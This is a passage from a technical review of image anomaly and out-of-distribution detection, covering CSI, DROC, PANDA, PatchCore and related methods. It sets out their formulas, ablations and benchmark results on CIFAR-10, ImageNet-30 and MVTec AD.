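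The norm can separate images whose similarities are almost equal. Suppose a new image of a dog has a similarity of 0.95 to its nearest training image and a norm of 11, while an image of a fox has a similarity of 0.93 and a norm of 7. Their scores are 10.5 and 6.5.

Because training included all four orientations, the detector can apply the score in each of them. It turns the test image by 90 degrees, compares it with training images turned by 90 degrees, and does the same for the other rotations. Summed over the shifting transformations $S$, the score is

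$$s_{\text{con-SI}}(x) = \sum_{S} \frac{1}{\bar n_S}\, s_{\text{con}}\big(S(x); \{S(x_m)\}\big).$$

Dividing by $\bar n_S$, the average norm of the training images in that orientation, keeps orientations with longer vectors from dominating the sum.

A second score comes from the rotation classifier. For each rotated copy, the detector takes the logit of the correct rotation, which is the number the linear layer computes before the softmax turns it into a probability. If $f$ is the encoder, $w_S$ the layer's weights for rotation $S$ and $\bar w_S$ the average of that logit over the training images,

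$$s_{\text{cls-SI}}(x) = \sum_{S} \frac{1}{\bar w_S}\, w_S \cdot f(S(x)).$$

Unlike probabilities, logits don't have to add up to 1, so a truck can get a low value for all four rotations. This avoids the problem Bergman and Hoshen found in softmax scores. The final CSI score is $s_{\text{con-SI}} + s_{\text{cls-SI}}$. Each of its eight terms averages about 1 on the training images, so a typical normal image scores about 8.

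On one-class CIFAR-10, the contrastive score averaged over the rotations reached an AUROC of 93.3%, compared with 92.7% for the norm alone and 90.1% for the similarity alone. On ImageNet-30, the three figures were 89.3%, 88.6% and 83.2%. Most of the score's performance thus comes from the norm, and comparing the test image with the training images adds less than a percentage point on either dataset.

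The detector also averages its score over randomly augmented copies of the test image. AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 92.2% with 4 copies and 94.1% with 40. Fixing the crop size at a moderate value, so that no copy shows only a tiny part of the image, raised this to 94.3%. The search for the nearest training image can take much less computation. When Tack and colleagues clustered the training embeddings and kept only the cluster centers, equal in number to 1% of the training images, AUROC fell by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on ImageNet-30.

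### Results without labels

In the one-class setting, CSI reached a mean AUROC of 94.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.1% for rotation plus translation, the best earlier method in the comparison. On CIFAR-100, where each of 20 broad groups of classes was treated as normal in turn, CSI scored 89.6%, compared with 79.8%. On ImageNet-30 it scored 91.6%, compared with 85.7%. The AUROC for invertebrates other than insects rose from Golan and El-Yaniv's 58.0% to 81.5%, though this was still CSI's weakest group.

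The averages hide some hard pairs of classes. For the CIFAR-10 pairs that CSI confused most, the result depended heavily on which class was normal:

| Pair | AUROC with the first class as normal | AUROC with the second class as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 67.0% | 90.3% |
| Deer and horses | 69.0% | 94.2% |
| Trucks and cars | 72.3% | 95.0% |

A detector trained on cats misses many dogs, but one trained on dogs catches most cats. Of the ten classes, cats had the lowest mean, 86.4%, and cars had the highest, 99.1%.

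CSI also outperformed rotation prediction when the normal data contained several unlabeled classes. With all of CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, its AUROC was 89.2%, compared with 79.0% for rotation prediction and 82.3% for rotation plus translation. The hardest OOD images were blends of two CIFAR-10 pictures, on which CSI scored 79.3% and rotation prediction 64.0%.

With ImageNet-30 as the normal data, CSI detected scenes from Places-365 with an AUROC of 78.3%, while earlier methods had been close to chance. It scored 97.1% on dogs, compared with 77.2% for rotation prediction. Scenes were still the hardest of the eight OOD sets, so the contrastive loss only reduced rotation prediction's weakness on them.

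### The labeled version

When class labels are available, CSI replaces NT-Xent with SupCon and gives every view a joint label for its class and rotation, so CIFAR-10 has 40 labels. For an upright dog, the positives are all upright dogs in the batch, and the negatives are rotated dogs and every image of another class. Upright dogs no longer repel each other, so this version avoids class collision. It also needs no separate rotation loss, because the joint labels already include the rotation.

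After this training, a linear classifier learns to predict the joint labels from the encoder's output. To classify an image $x$, CSI runs the classifier on all four rotated copies. From the copy turned by $S_k$ it takes only the logits for labels that include rotation $k$, one logit per class. Writing this list as $l_k(S_k(x))$, the class probabilities are

$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{4} \sum_{k} l_k(S_k(x))\Big)_y.$$

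The highest of these probabilities measures normality, as in the maximum softmax baseline. A cheaper variant trains a classifier on the ten ordinary labels and runs it once on the upright image. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data:

| Training | Classification accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 93.0% | 85.8% |
| SupCon | 93.8% | 88.6% |
| CSI, upright image only | 94.8% | 90.5% |
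| CSI, all four rotations | 96.1% | 92.2% |

The average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy also fell, from 6.4 points with ordinary training to 3.5 points with CSI on all four rotations. Without averaging over the rotations, CSI did not win on every dataset. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the upright-only version scored 96.5%, while SupCon scored 97.3%.

Labels help most where rotation alone gives a weak signal. With ImageNet-30 as the normal data, labels raised the AUROC on Places-365 from 78.3% to 94.0%. On pictures of food, they made almost no difference, and the AUROC was 89.2% without labels and 88.9% with them.

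### Where the improvement comes from

Tack and colleagues ran ablations on one-class CIFAR-10, removing or changing one component of the method at a time. Their baseline, plain SimCLR with the score $s_{\text{con}}$, reached 87.9%. This nearly matched the 88.4% that rotation prediction reached on the same network, even though SimCLR used no rotated images.

They then added each of six transformations to SimCLR, once as an aligned augmentation, which makes positives, and once as a shifting transformation, which makes negatives. One of the six, "shuffled pieces", cuts the image into equal parts and rearranges them. Another, a Sobel filter, keeps mainly the edges.

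| Transformation | AUROC when used for positives | AUROC when used for negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled pieces | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Blur | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Erased patch | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Sobel filter | 85.0% | 88.3% |

Using rotated copies as positives lowered detection performance by 11.4 points, while using them as negatives raised it by 6.4 points to 94.3%. An encoder that treats all orientations as the same has discarded information that helps separate dogs from other things. All six transformations helped at least slightly as negatives, and all except blur hurt as positives. Combining rotation with noise, blur or shuffled pieces added about 0.3 points to the 94.3%.

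SimCLR's own augmentations behave differently. Removing random cropping lowered AUROC to 55.7%, barely above chance, and removing the color changes or the conversion to gray lowered it to about 78%. A detector needs to learn to ignore some changes as well as notice others.

The full gain of 6.4 points combines several changes, since the runs with negatives also added the rotation classifier and a richer score. Separating the losses gives a clearer picture:

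| Training loss | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain SimCLR | 87.9% |
| Rotation classification only | 88.6% |
| Contrastive loss with rotated negatives only | 91.6% |
| Both | 94.3% |

Adding rotated negatives alone to plain SimCLR improved detection by 3.7 points. Some of that gain came from scoring, because the detector with rotated negatives averaged its score over rotations and plain SimCLR did not.

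Another experiment kept the fully trained network and varied only the score. The rotation classifier's score alone reached 93.8%, the contrastive score, which compares the test image with the training images, reached 93.3%, and their sum reached 94.3%. The same kind of rotation score reached only 88.6% on a network trained without the contrastive loss, so the contrastive loss helps mainly by producing a better encoder.

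CSI improved detection but not classification. When Tack and colleagues trained SimCLR and CSI on unlabeled CIFAR-10 and then fitted a linear classifier to the features, accuracy was 90.5% for SimCLR and 90.2% for CSI. They also tried using real photographs from outside the normal data as negatives, as outlier exposure does, but this made detection worse.

### Choosing a shifting transformation

The ablations used CIFAR-10's real anomalies to find the best transformation, which a user with only normal data can't do. Tack and colleagues therefore proposed a rule based on a quantity they call OOD-ness. It takes three steps:

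1. Train plain SimCLR on the normal images.
2. Apply the candidate transformation to normal images and treat the results as if they were OOD inputs.
3. Measure how well the SimCLR detector separates them from the unchanged images. This AUROC is the transformation's OOD-ness.

The rule is to choose the transformation with the highest OOD-ness. A value near 50% means the detector can't distinguish the transformed images from normal ones, so they would make poor stand-ins for outliers.

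On CIFAR-10, OOD-ness was 85.2% for rotation, 83.8% for shuffled pieces, 79.5% for erased patches, 76.0% for blur, 74.4% for noise and 69.2% for the Sobel filter. The rule correctly ranks rotation first and shuffled pieces second, but it is less reliable for predicting how much a transformation will help. Rotation and shuffled pieces differ by only 1.4 points in OOD-ness, but rotation improved on SimCLR by 6.4 points and shuffled pieces by 2.8. Erased patches rank third in OOD-ness but fifth in usefulness.

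The rule also has no upper limit. Tack and colleagues say the best artificial outliers should be semantically meaningful and near the normal data, but not too near. OOD-ness tests only whether they are too near. Replacing each photograph with colored static would probably score close to 100%, although static makes a useless outlier. Whoever chooses the candidate transformations has to exclude ones like this.

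Rotation's first clear failure came on textures. The normal data were the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), a collection of photographed surfaces and patterns, and the OOD data were pictures of textiles. A texture usually has no upright position, so a rotated texture is simply another normal texture. OOD-ness reflected this, at 50.6% for rotation and 75.7% for Gaussian noise. The detection results followed the same order:

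| Method, with DTD as normal and textiles as OOD | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain SimCLR | 70.3% |
| CSI with rotation | 65.9% |
| CSI with Gaussian noise | 80.1% |

Using rotated copies as negatives lowered detection performance by 4.4 points on the textures. When the rotated copies belong to the normal distribution, the contrastive loss pushes normal images away from other normal images, and the classification loss trains the network to recognize a difference that doesn't exist. Negatives made with noise raised performance by 9.8 points on the textures but only 1.4 on CIFAR-10, although the OOD-ness of noise was nearly the same on both. OOD-ness can therefore rank transformations for one dataset, but a given value doesn't predict the size of the gain on another.

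Tack and colleagues point out that images without a fixed orientation, such as those of steel surfaces, textiles and aerial views, are common in practice. On any of these, CSI's default settings could produce a worse detector than plain SimCLR.

### Independent benchmarks

Two later benchmarks compared CSI with many other methods on equal terms, always with several normal classes. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 methods, running each one once. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison, cleaned the data splits and averaged three runs on the smaller datasets. It also added rotation prediction, using the two-headed version by Hendrycks and colleagues.

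Both benchmarks divide the OOD data into a near group and a far group. For CIFAR-10 in version 1.5, the near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which both show everyday objects. "Near" is fairly loose here, since CIFAR-100 includes apples and CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles. The far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For CIFAR-100, the near group is CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group stays the same.

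*OpenOOD v1.5* gives these figures for near-group AUROC, far-group AUROC and classification accuracy, in that order. "Nearest neighbor" means nearest-neighbor scoring on the features of an ordinary classifier.

| Method | CIFAR-10: near / far / accuracy | CIFAR-100: near / far / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 / 90.7 / 95.1 | 80.3 / 77.8 / 77.3 |
| Nearest neighbor | 90.6 / 93.0 / 95.1 | 80.2 / 82.4 / 77.3 |
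| Rotation prediction | 92.7 / 96.6 / 95.4 | 76.4 / 88.4 / 76.0 |
| CSI | 89.5 / 92.0 / 91.2 | 71.5 / 66.3 / 61.6 |

Rotation prediction, the older method, did much better than CSI. On CIFAR-10, it had the best near-group result of any method trained without outlier data. On CIFAR-100, it had the best far-group result of any method, including those trained with real outliers. CSI performed about as well as the simple baselines on CIFAR-10 and far worse on CIFAR-100, where it also lost more than 15 points of accuracy.

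However, the comparison is uneven. Yang and colleagues state that they ran CSI in its fully unsupervised form, whereas rotation prediction used the class labels. The same seems to be true of version 1.5. Its CSI accuracy on CIFAR-10, 91.2%, is close to the 90.2% originally reported for unlabeled features and well below the 94.8% reported for the labeled version. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 also nearly matches the 61.2% measured in 2022. The benchmarks therefore show that CSI without labels is a poor substitute for a trained classifier when there are 100 normal classes. They don't show how the labeled version would have done or test the one-class setting, for which CSI became known.

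The 2022 benchmark also used handwritten digits as normal data, and CSI scored 75.8% on the near group, compared with 91.5% for maximum softmax probability. If CSI used the default rotations, this would be another case of an unsuitable transformation, because a 0 looks much the same upside down and a 6 becomes a 9.

On the near group for CIFAR-100, rotation prediction scored about four points below maximum softmax probability, perhaps because a network trained to recognize 100 kinds of object can also predict the rotation of many others. Its advantage also shrank on larger datasets. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as normal, it scored 76.5% on the near group and 90.0% on the far group, compared with 76.0% and 85.2% for maximum softmax probability. ASH, which only simplifies the activations of an already trained classifier, reached 78.2% and 95.7%.

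CSI is also slow. Yang and colleagues needed about five and a half hours (19,716 seconds) to train and test it on CIFAR-100. Maximum softmax probability took 77 seconds, but that excludes training the classifier. Among methods that also need their own training, G-ODIN, which changes the classifier's final layer, took 46 minutes, and LogitNorm, which changes its loss, took 2.3 hours. On ImageNet, CSI and the other methods that needed training exceeded the 48-hour limit. A year later, Zhang and colleagues tested several of those methods on ImageNet but still found CSI infeasible with their computers.

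Much of the computation comes from the design. Each image enters the network as eight views per epoch, and the original recipe runs for 1,000 epochs, which makes 8,000 passes per image. That is 80 times as many as in the 100-epoch training that both benchmarks use for ordinary classifiers. Testing also takes a lot of computation, because the detector scores dozens of copies of every image. Zhang and colleagues list even rotation prediction, which needs only four copies, among the methods whose running time at test may limit their practical use.

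## Why contrastive learning scatters a single normal class, and three remedies (2020–2026)

Without labels, CSI still suffers from class collision, because the loss pushes images of dogs apart. Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* that this is one of two problems the contrastive loss causes for a one-class detector. The other is uniformity, meaning that the loss spreads embeddings evenly over the sphere of possible directions and leaves no empty region where an outlier could stand out.

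### How one class fills the sphere

Le-Gia and Ahn (2023), in *Understanding Normalization in Contrastive Representation Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split the contrastive loss into two terms. For an anchor $i$ with positive $i^+$, NT-Xent becomes

$$\ell_i = -\frac{z_i\cdot z_{i^+}}{\tau} + \log\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau).$$

The first term, alignment, falls as the two views of an image move closer together. The second, uniformity, falls as the anchor moves away from everything else in the batch. As the number of negatives grows, a perfectly even spread over the sphere minimizes the second term.

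In two dimensions the sphere is a circle. Take a batch of four dogs with two views each, and suppose the encoder already puts both views of a dog at the same point. With $\tau = 0.5$, a clustered and a scattered arrangement compare as follows:

| | Dogs at 0°, 10°, 20° and 30° | Dogs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.86 | 0.46 |
| Similarity of a truck at 200° to the nearest dog | −0.94 | 0.94 |

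Training favors the scattered arrangement because its loss is a quarter as large. But the truck, which was 160 degrees from the nearest dog, is now 20 degrees from one. With 36 evenly spaced dogs, no point on the circle would be more than 5 degrees from a dog, so every truck would have a similarity of at least 0.996 to one of them.

Real embeddings have many more dimensions and never spread perfectly evenly, so the damage is usually partial. Sohn and colleagues found that with large batches, the output of the projection head, where the loss acts, was nearly uniform and detected anomalies only slightly better than chance. The encoder's output, one stage earlier, did much better. CSI uses the projection head's output, but its score includes the vector's length as well as its direction. Le-Gia and Ahn attribute normal images' longer vectors to the alignment term, so length may preserve a signal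 that the directions have lost.

In *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)*, Yousef and colleagues tracked the scattering by training SimCLR on single CIFAR-10 classes for thousands of epochs. Detection peaked within a few hundred epochs and then deteriorated badly, but a linear classifier fitted to the features stayed about as accurate. To measure the spread, they fitted a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere. Its density is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,\mu\cdot z)$, where $\mu$ is the average direction and $\kappa$ the concentration, and $\kappa = 0$ means a uniform spread. The concentration fell steadily during training. Since the features remained about as informative, their wider spread is the likely cause of the decline in detection.

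Scattering also matters when the normal data contain several classes. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, compared an ordinary classifier, SupCon and MoCo, a label-free contrastive method that draws its negatives from a stored queue. They scored test images in two ways. Kernel density estimation (KDE) measures how crowded the training embeddings are around the test image and needs no labels. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the image lies from each class center, relative to the spread of that class in each direction, and does need labels. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROCs were:

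| OOD data and score | Ordinary classifier | MoCo | SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, KDE | 95.0% | 57.4% | 96.2% |
| House numbers, Mahalanobis | 89.1% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100, KDE | 88.3% | 57.6% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | 87.5% | 78.4% | 90.2% |

MoCo performed close to chance until the score itself used class labels. Even then, it trailed well behind on CIFAR-100, whose images resemble the normal ones. Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that label-free contrastive learning can compete when the OOD data differ greatly from the normal data, but not on near-distribution outliers. However, it can also fail on very different data. With CIFAR-100 as normal and handwritten digits as OOD, MoCo's AUROC was 39.8% even with the Mahalanobis distance, so it tended to rate the digits as more normal than CIFAR-100's own test images.

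### Rotated copies as extra instances

Sohn and colleagues proposed a method, later known as DROC, that adds rotated copies of the images to the training data, as CSI does. In CSI the copies were meant to stand in for outliers, but in DROC they are meant to take up room on the sphere so that the upright images occupy only part of it.

On the circle, upright dogs might fill one quarter and the three sets of rotated dogs the other quarters. A detector that compares test images only with upright dogs could then recognize a truck as an outlier anywhere in the other three quarters. This grouping depends on the encoder's tendency to place similar images near each other. The loss doesn't guarantee it, because the loss repels two upright dogs by the same rule as an upright dog and a rotated one.

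Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the normal images and $a(\mathcal{X})$ the same images after transformation $a$, with the unchanged images included as one of the transformations. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\,x_i \sim P_{\cup_a a(\mathcal{X})}}\left[\log\frac{e^{\phi(A(x))\cdot\phi(A'(x))/\tau}}{e^{\phi(A(x))\cdot\phi(A'(x))/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M-1}e^{\phi(A(x))\cdot\phi(A(x_i))/\tau}}\right].$$

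Here $\phi$ is the projected vector scaled to length 1, $A$ and $A'$ are two random aligned augmentations, and $M$ is the batch size. The only change from ordinary contrastive learning is that the images come from the enlarged set. Unlike CSI, DROC has no rotation classifier. It also uses small batches, because fewer negatives reduce the pressure towards uniformity. A batch size of 32 worked best, and sizes below 16 prevented the encoder from learning useful features.

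Detection is a separate second stage. DROC discards the projection head and fits a simple detector to the encoder's outputs $f(x)$ for the normal training images. One option is a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around them. The other is KDE, with the normality score

$$\text{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_{y}\exp\big(-\gamma\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2\big),$$

where $y$ runs over the training images and $\gamma$ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. Each test image needs one pass through the network, compared with 160 for CSI.

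The separate detector also improved the AUROCs of rotation prediction, shown below. In the CelebA test, faces without eyeglasses are normal and faces with them are anomalies. For MVTec AD, the networks learned from small patches instead of whole images.

| Training | Detector | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | Rotation classifier | 86.8% | 51.4% | 71.0% |
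| Rotation prediction | KDE | 89.3% | 77.4% | 83.5% |
| Rotation prediction with a projection head | KDE | 91.3% | 69.5% | 86.3% |
| Contrastive | KDE | 89.0% | 84.6% | 80.2% |
| DROC | KDE | 92.4% | 85.6% | 86.5% |

Adding rotated copies to contrastive learning raised scores by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, 6.3 on MVTec AD and only 1.0 on CelebA. On MVTec AD, DROC did no better than rotation prediction with a projection head. The CIFAR-10 scores may be slightly too high, because Sohn and colleagues used 500 real CIFAR-10 anomalies to choose the learning rate, batch size and other settings, which they then kept for the other datasets.

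Several experiments tested whether the copies help by reducing uniformity. Across models trained with different batch sizes, with and without rotated copies, the logarithm of the projected vectors' distance from a uniform distribution correlated strongly with AUROC (0.914). This suggests that reducing uniformity helps, though batch size and rotation could also affect detection in other ways. An experiment with mirror images gives stronger evidence, because a mirrored dog is still a normal dog and so a poor imitation of an outlier. Adding mirrored copies as separate instances nevertheless raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 89.0% to 90.7%. Combining flips with 90-degree rotations gave 93.7%.

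Sohn and colleagues also rotated the CIFAR-10 images at random before training, so that rotated copies no longer looked different from normal data. Rotation prediction dropped to 60.7%, while DROC still reached 92.4%. This seems to conflict with CSI's result on textures, where rotated negatives made detection worse than plain SimCLR. The difference may arise because CSI also trains a rotation classifier, which has nothing to learn when the normal data have no upright position. But the two experiments used different data, and neither tested DROC on those textures.

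### Compactness without rotated copies

Yousef and colleagues object that rotated negatives build in two assumptions: that rotation changes the normal data, and that the rotated images resemble real outliers. A user with unfamiliar data may be unable to check either one. Their alternative changes the network and leaves the loss alone. Between the encoder $f$ and the projection head, they insert a step that scales every embedding to length 1:

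$$\hat{y} = \frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

The network can then reduce the loss only by changing an embedding's direction, not its length. Yousef and colleagues expected this to produce a denser representation. They gave an intuition rather than a proof, but their measurements supported it: with the extra step, SimCLR's embeddings stayed more concentrated and its detection performance declined much less over thousands of epochs.

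They also tried SimSiam, which has no negatives and therefore no term that pushes images apart. SimSiam makes two views of an image and computes projected vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$. A further small network, the predictor, turns them into $p_1$ and $p_2$. Training minimizes

$$-\cos(p_1, z_2) - \cos(p_2, z_1),$$

so each prediction moves towards the other view's projection. Mapping every image to one point would minimize this too. To prevent that, SimSiam treats $z_1$ and $z_2$ as fixed targets when it computes the weight updates. Blocking those updates also removes the signal that would teach the projection head to ignore length, so Yousef and colleagues scale its output to length 1 as well. With batches of 32, the two scaling steps together raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 78.0% to 92.9%. With batches of 512, the gain was only about two points.

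The biggest differences appeared when anomalies contaminated the training data. In each cell below, the first AUROC is for clean data and the second for training data in which 10% of the images are unlabeled anomalies:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 86.3% / 65.6% | 94.6% / 46.5% |
| SimCLR with scaling | 88.9% / 79.8% | 94.9% / 53.1% |
| SimSiam | 89.5% / 83.2% | 95.9% / 63.0% |
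| SimSiam with scaling | 91.7% / 86.3% | 95.0% / 75.3% |
| DROC | 92.5% / 80.5% | 94.5% / 76.6% |
| SimCLR with scaling and rotated negatives | 92.9% / 83.9% | 95.7% / 80.9% |

On contaminated CIFAR-10, SimSiam with scaling beat every method that used rotated copies. On contaminated Fashion-MNIST, clean CIFAR-10, and both clean and contaminated CIFAR-100, the best of these methods combined scaling with rotated negatives. The argument for dropping rotated copies therefore depends more on the assumptions they require than on accuracy where those assumptions hold.

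Anomalies in the training data seem to do much of their harm through the detector rather than the encoder. A detector that looks for nearby training images will accept a truck as normal if the training images include another truck. When Sohn and colleagues trained a contrastive encoder on contaminated data but fitted the detector to as few as 50 clean images, performance rose with the share of anomalies in the encoder's training data. They suggest that the encoder had learned to tell normal and anomalous images apart by contrasting them. So it may be worth checking 50 images by hand even when checking the whole training set is impractical.

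### Starting from pretrained features

The third remedy is to use an encoder trained on other data instead of learning one from the normal class. *PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) used a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and scored each test image by its average distance to the nearest normal training images. Without any further training, this reached an AUROC of 92.5% on one-class CIFAR-10, about the same as DROC. Learning from scratch is weakest on small datasets. On a dataset of 200 bird species with around 30 training images each, the pretrained network scored 95.3%, compared with 64.4% for rotation plus translation.

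Sohn and colleagues had also tried ImageNet features but got only 80.0% on CIFAR-10. Much of the gap may be due to their smaller network and their use of 32 by 32 pixel images, which are far smaller than such networks usually receive.

PANDA then fine-tunes the encoder $\psi$ to pull the normal images towards their average embedding $c$, which stays fixed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{compact}} = \sum_{x}\|\psi(x)-c\|^2.$$

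This is the Deep SVDD objective, and it has the same trivial solution, in which every image maps to $c$. The simplest protection is to stop after a fixed number of training steps. PANDA can also save several versions of the network during training and, for each test image, use the version in which the image lies farthest from the center relative to normal images. A third option penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for ImageNet classification. With this penalty, AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 92.5% to 96.2%, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 94.1%.

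Pretraining doesn't help every method. When Reiss and colleagues started the rotation-plus-translation detector from ImageNet weights, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% to 86.6%. The detector relies on the network failing to recognize the orientation of anomalies, but pretraining raised the network's accuracy on them from 51.6% to 61.3%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 94.0% to 92.3%.

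Reiss and Hoshen (2021) found in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection* that contrastive learning also fails when it starts from a pretrained encoder. Such an encoder already places the normal images in a small region of the sphere. The ordinary contrastive loss mainly spreads them out, which destroys the useful features. CSI dropped from 94.3% to 89.5% on CIFAR-10 when it started from ImageNet weights, although Reiss and Hoshen attribute that drop to its rotation classifier.

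Their remedy is to measure angles from the center of the normal data instead of from the origin. If $\phi$ is the encoder and $c$ the average of the normal images' scaled embeddings before fine-tuning, each image gets the vector

$$\theta(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|}-c,$$

and the NT-Xent formula uses the cosine similarities between these shifted vectors. Suppose three dogs lie at −20°, 0° and 20° on the unit circle. Measured from the origin, neighboring dogs have a similarity of 0.94 and the outer two 0.77, so the ordinary loss has strong reason to separate them. Their center is at about (0.96, 0). Measured from there, the similarities are −0.06 and −0.99. The dogs are already spread out, so training can concentrate on bringing the two views of each dog together.

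This reached 97.2% on CIFAR-10 with a large network, ResNet-152, and 98.6% with a vision transformer. Most of that comes from pretraining, since nearest-neighbor scoring with cosine similarity on the same ResNet-152 reached 95.8% without fine-tuning. When training started from random weights, the shifted loss did no better than ordinary contrastive losses.

Whole-image features are less suited to small defects, and Reiss and Hoshen got only 87.2% on MVTec AD. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which compares image patches. PatchCore passes each flawless training image through an ImageNet network and takes features from the middle layers, because the last layers are too specialized in recognizing ImageNet's objects. It then averages the features at each position with those of its neighbors to get one vector per patch.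 According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a category with 200 to 300 training images produces about 200,000 of these vectors.

To shrink this memory bank, PatchCore repeatedly keeps the vector farthest from those it has already kept, so that even rare kinds of normal patch remain represented. For a test image with patches $P(x)$ and a memory bank $\mathcal{M}$, the basic anomaly score is

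$$s^*(x) = \max_{p\in P(x)}\;\min_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\|p-m\|.$$

A screw with hundreds of normal patches and one scratched patch gets the scratched patch's score. PatchCore then adjusts this score according to how isolated the matching normal patch is. It reached 99.1% on MVTec AD with a quarter of the vectors and 99.0% with one hundredth of them. An ensemble of three larger networks reached 99.6%. None of these versions trains on the inspection images or uses artificial outliers.

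### Newer encoders

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly replaces the ImageNet classifier with encoders trained on far larger unlabeled image collections, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3. The biggest benefit is that detectors need fewer normal images. With DINOv3, the detector in *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) reached 96.1% on MVTec AD from one normal image per category. Few-shot results also depend heavily on the choice of encoder. In the few-shot tests of *Search is All You Need for Few-shot Anomaly Detection* (2025), DINOv2 scored 97.1%, compared with 88.1% for MoCo v3. MoCo v3's training was purely contrastive, while DINOv2 also learned by filling in hidden parts of images.

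Newer encoders can score lower than older ones. When *ADPretrain* (2025) put DINOv2 features into PatchCore, AUROC on MVTec AD was 95.5% with the base-size model and 97.6% with the large one, both below the 99.1% that PatchCore reached in 2021. On VisA, another set of product photographs, the base-size model scored 82.8%. Further pretraining designed for industrial anomalies raised the base-size model's scores to 99.0% on MVTec AD and 92.9% on VisA. MVTec AD has also become too easy to be much of a test for new encoders. In *MATCH* (2026), RD4AD, an established detector, scored only 86.6% per image on the industrial dataset Real-IAD with a small DINOv3 model.

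A single encoder also does not make a detector good at both defects and new kinds of object. *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (2025) compares two detectors that both use DINOv2. Dinomaly came second on MVTec AD, and GeneralAD came second on CIFAR-10. The paper's own method beat Dinomaly by a wide margin on semantic anomalies, and it beat GeneralAD when there were several normal classes.

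### What pretraining brings in

Comparing these scores directly with CSI's or DROC's is partly unfair, because a pretrained encoder was trained on a million or more outside images. Differences in network size add to the imbalance. When Reiss and Hoshen used ResNet-18, the same network as CSI, their lead on one-class CIFAR-10 shrank to half a point (94.8% against 94.3%). Their lead was much wider with only 200 training images (93.1% against 81.3%) and on larger photographs of cats and dogs (98.4% against 86.3%).

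ImageNet also contains many kinds of dogs, cats, trucks and ships. An encoder trained on it has already learned to separate the classes that a CIFAR-10 test treats as novel, so the test is easier than detecting a truly unfamiliar object. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) uses the name PT-OOD for data that are outside the normal classes but similar to the pretraining data. Reiss and colleagues reply that pretraining needs no images chosen to resemble the anomalies, happens once and requires almost nothing from the user. They regard the question of how well a detector can perform without outside data as mostly academic. That is a reasonable position for a user who just wants a working detector, provided the features transfer.

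Pretrained features often transfer, even to images far from ImageNet. On aerial photographs, Reiss and Hoshen's method scored 97.7%, while CSI scored 78.5%. On microscope images of white blood cells, PANDA's nearest-neighbor baseline scored 87.4%, while the best method without pretraining scored 75.4%.

House numbers are a clear exception. Yousef and colleagues treated one digit at a time as normal and the others as anomalies. SimSiam with scaling, trained from scratch, reached 94.9%. Pretrained ResNets scored between 61% and 70%, whether they had been trained on a million images or a billion, with or without labels, and fine-tuning on the normal digits didn't fix this. Features that separate a dog from a truck are apparently of little use for telling a 3 from an 8.

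Fine-tuning can also fail when normal and abnormal medical images differ only subtly. *Pediatric Otoscopy Video Screening with Shift Contrastive Anomaly Detection* (2021) applied the mean-shifted loss to images of children's ears, and the embeddings of normal and abnormal ears remained close together after training.

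## Artificial defects, from pasted patches to diffusion models (2021–2026)

Rotated copies are poor substitutes for the small defects that industrial inspection has to find. In *CutPaste* (2021), Li, Sohn and colleagues trained one network to predict rotations and another to recognize images in which they had cut out a patch and pasted it elsewhere. On MVTec AD, with the same architecture and kind of detector, rotation prediction reached a mean AUROC of 73.1% and cut-and-paste reached 90.9%. On one-class CIFAR-10, rotation prediction did better, with 91.3% compared with 69.4% for cut-and-paste.

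### Why rotation prediction misses a scratch

Li and colleagues suggest that predicting rotations teaches a network about objects but not about regularity, such as whether a surface is continuous or a pattern repeats. A bent bristle doesn't change which way up a toothbrush is, so the network can learn to predict the rotation without representing the bend.

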